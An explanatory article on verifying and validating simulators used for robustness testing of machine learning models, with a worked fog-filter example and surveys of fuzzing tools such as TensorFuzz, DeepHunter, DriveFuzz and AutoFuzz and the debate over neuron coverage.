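# Verification and Validation of Simulation-Based Robustness Testing for Machine Learning, Including Fuzzing

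## What verification and validation mean for a simulated robustness test

Robustness is how well a machine learning model keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Simulation-based robustness testing gives the model artificial inputs, or places it in artificial surroundings, and records whether it still performs acceptably. The simulator is the software that produces these inputs or surroundings. It can be anything from a few lines of code that blur a photograph to a virtual driving world with traffic, weather and physics.

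Verification checks whether a simulator does what its designers intended, which a bug can prevent. Validation checks whether, for a stated purpose, the simulator adequately resembles the world in which the model will work. A simulator can work exactly as designed and still fail validation. A test result depends on both checks, which are easy to confuse, partly because the terms have other meanings in machine learning.

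### The parts of a test

Suppose a company has a pedestrian detector, a neural network that takes a picture from a car's camera and draws boxes around the people in it. The company wants to know whether the detector works in fog. It owns thousands of clear-weather photographs and very few foggy ones, so an engineer writes a filter that adds fog to a clear photograph. For each pixel the filter computes

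I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−b d).

J is the brightness of the pixel in the clear photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255. d is the distance in metres from the camera to the object in that pixel, b is the density of the fog per metre, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the fog's own light makes up the rest.

With b = 0.02 per metre, d = 50 m and A = 220, t is exp(−1), or about 0.37. A pixel of brightness 60 on a pedestrian's dark coat becomes 60 × 0.37 + 220 × 0.63, which is about 161. A background pixel of brightness 120 at the same distance becomes about 183. The contrast between coat and background falls from 60 steps to 22, which makes the pedestrian harder to detect.

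The test has five parts. An input generator chooses the photograph and the value of b. It might step through a list or be a fuzzer, a program that automatically produces large numbers of altered inputs. The filter is the simulator, and the detector is the model under test. An oracle, the rule or instrument that decides whether a test passed or failed, compares the detector's boxes with the pedestrian's known position. The verdict is the resulting pass or fail. A driving simulator has the same parts, but they form a loop because the model under test brakes or steers, which changes the next picture it receives. The generator in a driving simulator supplies a whole scenario, which NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines as the conditions, parameters and timeline that drive a run.

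The oracle needs closer checking than it usually gets. Fog does not move people, so the simplest rule is that the detector should find the same pedestrians in the filtered image as in the clear one. This is metamorphic testing, in which testers alter the input in a way that should not change the answer and check that the answer stays the same. VALU3S's *V&V of machine learning-based systems using simulators*, a method description from a European research project, gives filters on camera input as one example of such alterations. But the rule stops working when fog removes nearly all the contrast. At b = 0.05 and d = 100 m, t is about 0.007, and the 60 steps of contrast shrink to less than half a step, which an ordinary 8-bit image cannot record. If the oracle still requires a detection, the reported failure is an error in the oracle, since no detector could avoid it.

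Testers simulate fog because they cannot count on real fog of the right density when they need it, and they should not ask a person to walk in front of a test car in it. VALU3S recommends simulation where collecting or labelling data is difficult or costly, where real tests endanger people, where the existing data cover too few situations, and where testers need to repeat a test exactly or run it at scale. A simulator also lets testers show the same pedestrian in the same pose on the same street at twenty fog densities, which is not possible in real weather.

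None of this has replaced physical testing. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), a report from a workshop of 53 researchers and practitioners, describes simulators as cheap and widely used but still treats field testing as the gold standard.

### What the two words mean

Simulation engineers defined verification and validation well before anyone wanted to test neural networks in simulation. In their writing, "model" usually means the simulator, not a trained network, which confuses machine learning readers. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines verification as ensuring that the computer program and its implementation are correct, and validation as substantiating that a simulator, within the domain where it applies, has "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application".

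NASA wrote its standard in response to a 2004 internal report and the findings of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and revised it in 2024. The standard's definitions are close to Sargent's. Verification determines how far a simulation complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation determines how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". NAFEMS's *Verification and Validation* has a shorter version that many engineers know, in which verification checks whether we solved the equations right and validation checks whether we solved the right equations.

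For the fog filter, code that returns 161 for the pixel above is verified on that case. It is just as easy to work out by hand that the picture should come back unchanged at b = 0, and that every pixel should approach 220 as d grows very large. Validating the filter means finding out whether the detector errs on filtered pictures as it does in real fog, for instance at night with headlight glare. Neither these checks nor reading the code can show this, because neither involves real fog.

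Whether verification or validation should catch a defect depends on the specification. For example, the fog formula describes amounts of light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a curved scale that suits the human eye. If the specification requires converting to amounts of light first and the code skips that step, the filter has a bug that verification should catch. If the specification applies the formula directly to the stored values, the code is correct but the design is an approximation, and only validation can show whether the approximation matters. The images are identical in both cases, so a team without a written specification cannot verify its simulator, because it has nothing to compare the code with.

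Sargent divides the work further, and his divisions fit even this small filter:

- Conceptual model validation looks at the assumptions before anyone runs the code. The filter assumes fog of even density and a single brightness A across the whole picture. Is that reasonable for the purpose?
- Computerized model verification asks whether the program implements the formula.
- Operational validation compares the output with reality, over the range of conditions in which the simulator is to serve.
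- Data validity concerns the numbers that go in. The filter needs a distance for every pixel, and if the distance map puts a pedestrian at 80 m who stood at 50 m, a correct formula in correct code will still draw the wrong fog.

### Intended use and fidelity

Intended use is the question the simulated test is meant to answer, and a simulator can be valid only for a particular question. Sargent holds that if a simulator serves several questions, its users must determine its validity for each, and that it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another.

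Suppose the detector misses 11% of pedestrians in filtered pictures and 13% in real fog of the same density. If the company only needs to know whether the miss rate stays under 20%, this gap of two percentage points is harmless. If it wants to choose between two detectors whose miss rates differ by one percentage point, the same gap from the same filter could reverse the choice.

The acceptable range of accuracy, meaning how large a gap is tolerable, should be specified before development of the simulator starts or very soon after, as Sargent recommends. NASA (2026), in the handbook that accompanies its standard, explains that people who choose the criteria after seeing the results, with money and time running short, are liable to accept what they have. In the invented example, the company cares about missed pedestrians, so it should compare miss rates. Matching pixel values is at best a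 step towards matching those rates.

Fidelity is a narrower idea, meaning how closely a simulator reproduces a given aspect of reality, such as appearance, motion or timing. Le Goues and colleagues describe a range from fast simulators that approximate the world with simple mathematics to slow ones with elaborate physics and graphics engines, and fidelity varies with the objective, the required accuracy and the cost. High fidelity is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. The fog filter lacks moving droplets and a wet road, and a person might spot the fake at once, but it could still be valid if the detector misses the same pedestrians in simulated and real fog. A photorealistic renderer could be invalid if it leaves out one faint cue that the detector relies on, because a network may be sensitive to different things from those people notice when they judge realism by eye.

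Validation also needs something to compare the simulation with, which NASA calls the referent. It can be the real system, a similar system, or a higher-fidelity simulation. For the filter, the natural referent is photographs from a foggy road. Photographs from a fog chamber would be easier to get, but the argument for the filter would then be no stronger than the argument that chamber fog resembles road fog.

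### Other uses of the same words

In machine learning, "verification" often refers to formal verification of a neural network, a mathematical proof that the network's output has some property for every input in a defined set. For example, a proof might show that the detector keeps its box around a certain pedestrian for every value of b from 0 to 0.02. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of deployment problems, lists simulation-based testing under test-based verification and lists formal verification separately. Even a correct proof over filtered pictures applies only to the filter's formula, so the car may still hit someone if real fog does not follow that formula.

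"Validation" has an even more common second meaning. Engineers training a network set aside part of the data, called the validation set, to choose settings or decide when to stop training. A good score on that set shows that the network does well on data like its training data, but it is not evidence that any simulator resembles the world. The one connection between the two meanings is that simulators also have adjustable numbers, and NASA warns that a team can tune a simulator until it fits the comparison data and nothing else. To prevent this, the handbook recommends what machine learning engineers already do, which is to tune on one portion of the data and keep the rest back to check the tuning.

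Verification and validation can also refer to the product. IEEE SA's *Simulation, Testing, Verification, and Validation (STV2) of Autonomous Driving* (2024), a white paper from a working group of the engineering standards body, applies both terms to the driving system. Verification confirms that the system meets its design criteria, and validation confirms that it serves its purpose for users in real conditions. Simulation is one of the tools used for both. So a supplier's claim to have "validated the detector in simulation" is about the detector, and doesn't establish that anybody validated the simulation.

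### Four combinations

If a fog filter is neither verified nor validated, a pass shows that the detector coped with some altered pictures, but nobody knows what the alteration was or what it represents. A failure is hardly more informative, because the detector may be weak in fog, the code may contain an error, or the formula may describe fog poorly. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, explains that when a complex simulation goes wrong, a coding error and an inadequate model can be impossible to tell apart, because any comparison with the world tests both at once. An engineer can still look at the failing picture. If the pedestrian is plainly visible and the detector missed her, that is worth knowing however the picture was produced.

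With verification alone, the tester knows precisely what the pictures are. A pass means that the detector handles fog as the formula describes it, at the densities and distances in the test. A failure means that it does not, and since the tester can rule out a bug in the filter (on the checked cases at least), the search for a cause can turn to the detector and the oracle. These results are sound for simulated fog but may not hold for real fog. A pass may be a false clearance, where the detector passes in simulation but fails in the real world, and a failure may be a false alarm, where the reverse happens. Both happen in practice. Le Goues and colleagues blame the gap between simulators and reality, at least in part, for faults that appear in the field after extensive simulation, and for simulated faults that are unlikely ever to occur there. Many published robustness scores from image filters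 rest on verification alone, and some filters are not even fully verified.

Teams often validate a simulation without verifying it. For example, a team might compare the detector's miss rates on filtered pictures and on real foggy ones, find that they agree, and never check the code against the formula. A pass or a failure is then decent evidence about real fog, as long as the test resembles the cases in the comparison. The comparison does not support either result at a distance or fog density it did not include, because the agreement may have come from something that does not hold there.

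When the filter has both properties, a pass is evidence, though not proof, that the detector works in real fog, and a failure is probably a fault that the engineers should fix. The verdict holds only within what NASA calls the domain of validation, the region of inputs for which the simulator's responses compare favourably with the referent. For example, a pass on 10,000 daytime pictures from a filter validated for daytime is not evidence that the detector works at night. The verdict is also limited by the accuracy of that comparison, applies only to the pictures that the generator chose, and depends on the oracle applying a sensible rule.

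### Why verify a simulator that already matches reality

A simulation's code needs checking even when its output agrees with reality. Filtered pictures may affect the detector as real fog does only because two errors cancel on the cases that the team compared, and those errors may not cancel on new cases.

Suppose that real fog follows the formula exactly, with b = 0.02 and A = 220. The programmer mistakenly codes t as exp(−2 b d), so the fog thickens twice as fast as it should. The team has no direct measurement of A, but it has real photographs of a pedestrian in a dark coat, 50 m away in fog, whose coat pixels have a value of about 161. The team adjusts A until the filter also gives 161, which happens at A = 177. The filter's output then matches the coat pixels in the photographs, even though both the code and the value of A are wrong.

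| Distance to the coat | Brightness in real fog | Brightness from the faulty filter |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 123 | 134 |
| 50 m | 161 | 161 |
| 100 m | 198 | 175 |

The faulty filter makes the coat too bright at 25 m and too dark at 100 m. At 50 m the coat matches, but a background pixel of brightness 120 comes out at 169 instead of 183, so the pedestrian differs from the background by 8 brightness levels rather than the 22 in real fog. The detector will therefore miss people in these pictures whom it would find on the road. An error that made the fog too thin would be worse for a car, because it would make the detector look safer than it is.

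A careful team would have exposed this by taking more real photographs at several distances. But a comparison on real fog is expensive, while setting b = 0.02 and d = 50 and checking whether t is 0.37 or 0.14 takes almost no effort and finds the slip directly. NASA advises completing verification before comparing a simulator with measurements, and calls the reverse order highly risky. A team that validates first assumes that the code works, has no reliable basis for scenarios outside the comparison, and may declare a simulator valid while errors remain in it. It may also blame a mismatch on the design when the fault is in the code, and then rewrite a correct formula. The handbook adds that tuning depends on a fully functional and verified simulator; in the fog example, tuning A hid the slip.

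Some philosophers of science doubt that verification and validation can be separated in large simulations. Pronskikh discusses one such claim, by Eric Winsberg, and argues that practitioners can mitigate the problem in many fields, if not all. In his own field, particle accelerators, specialists can check the code for a single simple magnet against an exact solution of the equations. Nobody has an exact solution for the whole machine, so they have to compare its simulation with measurements. He recommends leaving verified components unchanged during validation and simulating the same system with two or more different models. Under the first recommendation, the fog team should have tested the function for t on its own, then left it unchanged while fitting anything to photographs. The advice seems right for small filters but harder to follow for a driving simulator, where rendering, physics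 and traffic come from different suppliers and all change with each release.

### Why validate a simulator that has no bugs

Verification checks compare the code with the design, so they can't show whether the designers left out something important. Even if the slip is fixed, A is back at 220 and the filter reproduces the formula to the last decimal, the formula still uses one value of A for the whole picture. That is tolerable by day, when light reaches the fog from all over the sky, but at night the light comes from headlamps and street lamps. The car's own beams light up the fog just ahead of it, oncoming lamps have bright halos, and a pedestrian beside a halo may vanish while another a few metres away stays visible. No single A produces such a picture. In the dark, the camera also lengthens its exposure and amplifies noise, and the photograph the filter started from has none of these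 effects.

The code here is not at fault, so testing it will not reveal the problem. NASA makes a similar point about numerical methods. A calculation can settle on a stable answer as its steps grow finer, but only comparison with the real system can determine whether that answer is accurate enough. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, list factors that simulators often leave out because they seem minor: friction, air resistance, changes in light, noise and sensor delays. Each omission is reasonable at the time, but whether it matters depends on what the model under test has learned to use, which the model's designers often do not know.

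Le Goues and colleagues find that more sophisticated physics and graphics engines reduce the problem within a limited domain but do not generalize. They also find that the measurements needed for validation may not exist in places such as space or disaster zones.

Validation is never quite finished either. Sargent notes that a simulator is invalid if it is not accurate enough under even one set of conditions, that success under many sets does not guarantee validity everywhere, and that each further gain in confidence costs more than the last. Teams therefore test until they have enough confidence for the decision at hand. For the fog filter, that means deciding which kinds of fog, distances and times of day matter, and getting real photographs from each, including some taken at night if the car will drive then.

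## How fuzzing and guided fuzzing generate test inputs

If an engineer lists the photographs and fog densities for the fog test by hand, the test covers only the cases the engineer thought of. A team also cannot test every combination, because 5,000 photographs with 20 settings each for fog, brightness, blur and rotation make 800 million pictures. Fuzzing draws altered inputs at random from these combinations. Guided fuzzing also uses feedback from earlier runs to choose which inputs to alter next.

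### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts with a pool of seeds, the existing inputs from which it makes altered ones. For the pedestrian detector, these could be clear photographs in which the detector finds everybody. The fuzzer then repeats five steps until its time runs out:

1. It chooses a seed from the pool, at random or by some priority.
2. It alters the seed, for instance by adding fog of a random density or turning the picture by two degrees. Programmers call this mutation.
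3. It runs the model under test on the altered input.
4. It applies the oracle. If the detector has lost a pedestrian whom it found in the seed, the fuzzer saves the picture as a failure.
5. It puts the altered input into the pool as a new seed, or discards it.

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes how a fuzzer for ordinary programs flips bits, replaces blocks of a file or splices two files together, and reports an input when the program crashes. This approach does not suit neural networks, because a photograph with randomly flipped bits may be unrecognisable and a detector that misses a pedestrian does not crash. Fuzzers for neural networks therefore need alterations that keep the image usable, and an oracle such as the metamorphic rule that adding fog should not change which pedestrians the network detects.

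Guidance determines which inputs the fuzzer keeps at step 5. An unguided fuzzer has no basis for choosing between altered pictures, and Xie and colleagues warn that if it keeps them all, the useful ones become hard to find in the queue. A guided fuzzer takes a measurement during step 3 and keeps an input only if the measurement shows something new. Kept inputs become seeds, so small alterations can build up over many rounds into one that no single round would have produced.

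### What guidance adds

A program that reads four bytes might crash only if they spell "FOG!". Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A fuzzer that picks each input independently at random needs about that many tries on average to trigger the crash.

Now suppose that the program checks the bytes from left to right and stops at the first mismatch, and that the fuzzer can detect how many checks an input passed. The fuzzer starts with AAAA, which passes none. On each try it picks one of the four positions at random, writes a random byte there, and keeps the result only if it passes more checks than the best seed so far. Eventually it produces FAAA, then mutates that until it reaches FOAA. Each advance needs the right position (1 chance in 4) and the right value (1 in 256), so it takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average. All four advances take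 4,096 tries on average, about a millionth of the number blind fuzzing needs.

The saving depends heavily on the assumptions. If a correct byte registered in any position, not just the next one, the average would fall to about 2,100, because at first a hit in any of the four positions would count. But if the program compared all four bytes in a single operation, the fuzzer could not detect partial progress. It would then do worse than blind guessing and never find the word, because it changes one byte at a time and discards every result that gets no further than AAAA. So guidance needs a signal that changes before the failure happens and that leads towards the failure when followed.

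### From program paths to activations

Two popular fuzzers for ordinary software, AFL and libFuzzer, get their signal from small recording instructions that a tool adds to the program before the test. These instructions log which way the program goes at each if-statement, and the sequence of these branches is the input's path. FAAA passes one check and FOAA passes two, so they take different paths. A path-guided fuzzer keeps an input if its path is new. In practice, fuzzers often record something coarser, such as the set of branches taken, because the number of full paths grows too fast. A loop that passes one if-statement 30 times has over a billion possible paths.

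*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why this does not carry over to neural networks. A network's code is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. Most of its branches depend on the sizes of the matrices, which do not change from one input to the next, so the detector runs the same lines whether it finds the pedestrian or misses her. A fuzzer that tracked only which lines run would detect nothing new in the miss and would not use that input to generate others.

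What does change is the activations, the numbers that the neurons put out. Fuzzers for networks track these, and some treat the pattern of active and inactive neurons as a kind of path. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

A neuron is on if its output is above zero. Four inputs are enough to produce every pattern:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Pattern |
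|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | both off |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | only h1 on |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | only h2 on |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.7 | both on |

Complete coverage of the patterns here would not show that any of the inputs in the table is realistic. If x1 and x2 were the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, a camera might never record 0.3 beside 0.9. Complete coverage would also not rule out further failures, because a fuzzer can cover a pattern by testing a single input, and other inputs with the same pattern may give different outputs. Suppose the network outputs yes when h1 + h2 is above 0.5. Both neurons are on for (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.5), but the first input gives a sum of 0.8 and a yes, while the second gives 0.4 and a no.

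The number of possible on/off patterns, like the number of paths, grows exponentially. The smallest network in the DeepHunter experiments has 52 neurons, which could in principle form 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, patterns, and the largest has 94,059 neurons. A fuzzer that kept every picture with a new pattern would again keep almost all of them.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed a much coarser measure called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In the small network, (0.9, 0.8) alone gives 100% neuron coverage if the threshold is 0. If the threshold is 0.25, all four inputs together reach only 50%, since h1 never rises above 0.1. Real networks show a similar spread. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, three networks in *DeepXplore* reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.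 Coverage can no longer guide the choice of new inputs once it reaches 100%, and Odena and Goodfellow cite work in which only 25 random MNIST images took a classifier close to that level.

### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that is hard to exhaust, quick to compute and independent of how the network is built. Their tool, TensorFuzz, stores the activations of each input in its pool as a point in space. For each altered input, the tool finds the nearest stored point and keeps the input if the distance exceeds a set value L. Tracking only the network's final outputs, or the layer before them, often worked well.

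For the small network, suppose that L = 0.15 and the pool holds (0.1, 0.2), whose activations are (0, 0). The input (0.2, 0.1) has activations (0.1, 0), only 0.1 away, so TensorFuzz discards it even though its on/off pattern is new. It keeps (0.3, 0.9), whose activations are 0.2 away, and (0.9, 0.8), whose activations are about 0.51 from their nearest neighbour. It also keeps (0.7, 0.5), whose pattern is not new, because its activations, (0.2, 0.2), are 0.2 from their nearest neighbour. L determines how fine the search is, and users have to tune it.

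TensorFuzz favours recently added seeds, on the theory that mutating them is more likely to produce new coverage. It mutates images by adding random noise, with an optional limit on how much any pixel may differ from the original, and mutates text by deleting, inserting or replacing one character. The user supplies the test oracle.

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search. In one experiment, they trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation, so that some inputs would produce "not a number", the value computers return for undefined results such as 0/0. The network had 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST caused the error. TensorFuzz found an input that caused it in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

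In another experiment, they cut the precision of a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on the network's input scale, and for 70% of the images it started from, it found an altered version on which the two networks disagreed. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of alterations. Over 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, TensorFuzz got the model to write six of ten forbidden words and random search got it to write one, but both made it repeat a word too often.

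These are fair comparisons of testing with and without guidance, and the differences in the first two are large enough to be convincing. But the comparisons are small, the networks were simple, the undefined value was a planted fault, and the language result rests on a single run of each method. The oracles were also unusually clear, since a program can detect an undefined value or a disagreement without being given the right answer.

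### DeepHunter

Random noise is a narrow kind of change, but less restricted changes soon produce images that no person could read, and a failure on such an image is weak evidence about the network. DeepHunter, by Xie and colleagues, uses eight alterations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four change the image's geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating).

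DeepHunter tries to preserve a picture's meaning with two rules. It may shift or rotate a picture only once in the chain of changes that starts from the seed, since repeated shifts and rotations tend to ruin it. It may change pixel values repeatedly, but the result must either differ from a reference picture in only a small share of pixels, by any amount, or have no pixel that differs by more than a set fraction of the full range. The reference is the seed as it looked just after any shift or rotation, because moving a photograph two pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value but not what the photograph shows. If the network's answer then changes, DeepHunter counts an error. Xie and colleagues assume that the rules preserve meaning under cautious settings, and later evidence on the realism of altered inputs tests that assumption.

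DeepHunter can use any of six criteria as feedback. Several rely on the range of values that each neuron produced during training. To avoid keeping many near-duplicates, the tool divides neuron values into intervals and counts an input as new only if at least one value falls into an interval not seen before. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours with each criterion on seven image classifiers, starting from seeds that the networks classified correctly. The table gives the average coverage before and after fuzzing, and the number of distinct images that triggered errors across all seven networks.

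| Criterion | What counts as covered | Coverage of seeds | Coverage after fuzzing | Error-triggering pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | a neuron above a threshold | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | one of k equal sections of a neuron's training range | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Neuron boundary | a value above or below the training range | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | a value above the training range | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
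| Top-k | a neuron among the k most active in its layer | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | a neuron among the k least active in its layer | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

DeepHunter can raise coverage and finds many errors, but the two do not seem to rise together. Coverage rose by 47 percentage points under the k-multisection criterion and by only four under bottom-k, yet DeepHunter found fewer errors with k-multisection. This is only a hint, because the two percentages measure different things. The error counts also come without an unguided run for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the errors DeepHunter would have found without feedback.

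Guidance did harm in one experiment, where DeepHunter used neuron coverage as feedback and found no errors in a network called ResNet-20. With each of the other five criteria, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 error-triggering pictures. After 24 batches with neuron coverage, no altered picture activated a neuron that earlier ones had not, so DeepHunter stopped keeping new pictures. From then on it could only make single alterations to old pictures, and under the cautious rules a single alteration was too mild to fool the network.

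Fuzzed inputs can reveal differences between models that perform equally well on the original seeds. Xie and colleagues took generated images that a fully trained network classified correctly and tested copies of the network saved earlier in training on them. Every copy had classified all the seeds correctly, but on images generated with the neuron boundary criterion, one early copy scored 88.4% and a later one 96.9%.

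### Fuzzing whole driving scenarios

To test the complete system, a fuzzer has to alter the scenario in a driving simulator and let the car drive. Testing the detector alone is not enough, because missing a pedestrian in one frame may do no harm if the detector detects them in the next, and even a perfect detector does not help if the planner does not use its output.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, built DriveFuzz, a fuzzer for driving systems. Each seed is a map with a start and a destination, and the driving system has already completed the route safely in sunshine without traffic. DriveFuzz adds vehicles, pedestrians and slippery patches, and changes the weather. Some of the added road users obey every traffic rule, while others follow scripted manoeuvres, travel blindly in a straight line, or stand still. DriveFuzz limits their speeds and starting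 positions to exclude collisions that no driver could avoid. The oracle reports a collision, speeding, leaving the lane, running a red light, or standing still for over 60 seconds without a reason.

Code coverage turned out to be useless as feedback. While DriveFuzz tested a driving system called Autoware for six hours, code coverage levelled off at about 32%, but the car went on behaving in new ways and causing new collisions. The tool scores how badly the car drove instead:

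score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d).

Here d is the smallest distance to any other road user, and c sets how much a near miss counts. With c = 10, a run with 12 such events and a closest approach of 2 m scores −17. A run with 3 events and a closest approach of 0.5 m scores −23. In each cycle DriveFuzz adds one road user or slippery patch, tries several variations, and carries the lowest-scoring one into the next cycle. A near miss can therefore guide the search before anything has gone wrong, as a matched byte does.

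DriveFuzz found 33 previously unknown bugs: 17 in Autoware, 13 in a driving agent that comes with the CARLA simulator, and 3 in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten of them when Kim and colleagues published the results. Most of the bugs were ordinary logic errors that had little to do with trained networks. In one, Autoware measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and its planner then treated the car as a point, so the bumper clipped obstacles on turns. Testing one component alone might not have revealed either mistake.

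Over three six-hour runs of each, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours with feedback and 10 without it. This is decent evidence that the score helps, although all 19 came from the same three bugs, and the seed had already exposed one of them. The comparison shows that guidance found more failures, but not that it found more faults. The score can also miss a danger. If someone paints a false curved lane on a straight road, a car may follow it smoothly onto the pavement and still get a good score.

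*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, which uses a different kind of guidance. The tester chooses a type of situation, such as turning right behind a car that slows down. AutoFuzz then varies 11 to 47 of its settings, including the weather and the positions and speeds of other road users. It takes the permitted values from the simulator's programming interface, so it avoids running scenarios that the simulator would reject.

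A simulation takes about 40 seconds, so AutoFuzz selects which scenarios to run. After each round, it trains a small neural network on all previous runs to predict which new scenarios will cause a violation, then runs the most promising ones. If a violation is predicted with less confidence, AutoFuzz first adjusts the scenario's settings to raise its predicted chance, then moves any settings outside the permitted values back within them.

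One failure it found shows why such failures are hard to find by chance. The car under test follows another car towards a junction where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car in front travels at 4 m/s, the car under test detects the pedestrian early and brakes. If the car in front travels at 2 m/s, the car under test detects her late but is moving slowly enough to stop. Of these three speeds, only 3 m/s leads to a collision with her.

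AutoFuzz ran 700 simulations for each of three driving controllers and found 725 distinct violations in total. A controller that had learned to drive from camera images committed 575 of them. The other two followed fixed rules and received the true positions of everything around them, which made violations harder to find. Across four types of situation, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best competing method. On Apollo, an industrial driving system, it found an average of 76 distinct violations, compared with 51 and 16 for two competing methods given the same number of simulations.

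By default, AutoFuzz counts two violations as distinct if at least 10% of their settings differ, and a numerical setting differs only if it has moved by half its range. This rule stops AutoFuzz from counting the same crash twice because a parked car changed colour. But the rule compares settings, not causes, so the 725 violations may come from far fewer faults. They also don't give a failure rate for real roads, because AutoFuzz is designed to search for failures.

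Zhong and colleagues also used the violations to repair the camera-based controller. They retrained it on runs in which a rule-based controller had handled the same scenarios safely. It then passed 75% to 100% of the previously failed scenarios that they had kept out of the retraining. Those scenarios came from the same situations and the same fuzzer as the retraining scenarios, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of situations.

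### Does neuron coverage lead to faults?

The driving fuzzers use signals that are obviously linked to crashes, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether neuron coverage has any such link.

The case for neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where a test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from this reasoning: tests that cover more code are more likely to find a problem, so tests of a network should cover as much neuron activity as possible. The analogy is doubtful because a network's mistake usually comes from many neurons acting together, and other inputs may already have activated each of them.

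The early evidence was thin as well. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites preliminary signs that neuron coverage is associated with finding defects. It also cites a study called DeepGauge, in which several kinds of coverage tended to rise when the test set included adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often invisible alterations that make a network answer wrongly. DeepGauge showed only that failing inputs tend to raise coverage. It did not show the converse, which a fuzzer relies on when it keeps inputs that raise coverage in the hope that they lead to failures.

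*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the apparent success of coverage criteria. Its preliminary exploration found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search designed to find adversarial inputs would then succeed with or without high coverage, and its success would be wrongly attributed to coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

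Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the claim on a larger scale. They started from two standard adversarial attacks, which calculate how the network's error changes with each pixel and alter the picture accordingly. They added a second goal to each attack, spreading activity over more neurons, which raises neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 sets of tests, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car.

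Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the attack's success in fooling the network, while 33 showed a negative correlation of any strength. Higher coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results, and with outputs concentrated in a few classes in 21. The small number of strong positive correlations with attack success suggests that neuron coverage is a poor guide to failures.

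Part of the damage may come from the method, because an attack that has to pursue a second goal will often do worse at its first, whatever the second goal is. A fuzzer instead makes random alterations and keeps those that happen to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and warn specifically against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they do not call it useless.

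In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) generated tests with the fuzzer DeepHunter and retrained networks on them. Higher coverage did not reliably produce better networks, and DeepHunter uncovered fewer defects than a standard gradient-based attack. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated the study on four datasets and nine networks and confirmed both findings.

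Yang and colleagues checked step 5 of the loop more directly. They retrained some networks on the DeepHunter pictures that had raised coverage, which the fuzzer keeps, and others on the pictures that had not, which it discards. The resulting networks showed no significant difference in quality, which suggests that the feedback does little to select better pictures for retraining. The check does not show whether the kept pictures make better seeds, which is the other reason for keeping them.

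In the same experiments, retraining on the failures from gradient-based attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and retraining on DeepHunter's failures did not repair those from gradient-based attacks. This held even when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to the smooth pixel changes that gradient-based attacks make. A team that ran only the more productive gradient-based attacks would therefore miss failures that the fuzzer finds. Gradient-based attacks also need a goal that can be approached gradually. Odena and Goodfellow point out that there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary output is to "not a number", so it is unclear what goal a gradient-based attack on their planted fault would use.

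Another reply is that neuron coverage was a crude first attempt. Later criteria compare a test's activations with those from training, trace decisions through the network much as one traces a path through a program, or measure the variety of the inputs instead of neuron activity. Neural Coverage (NLC), a prominent criterion from 2023, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together. Its proponents report that it outperforms earlier criteria.

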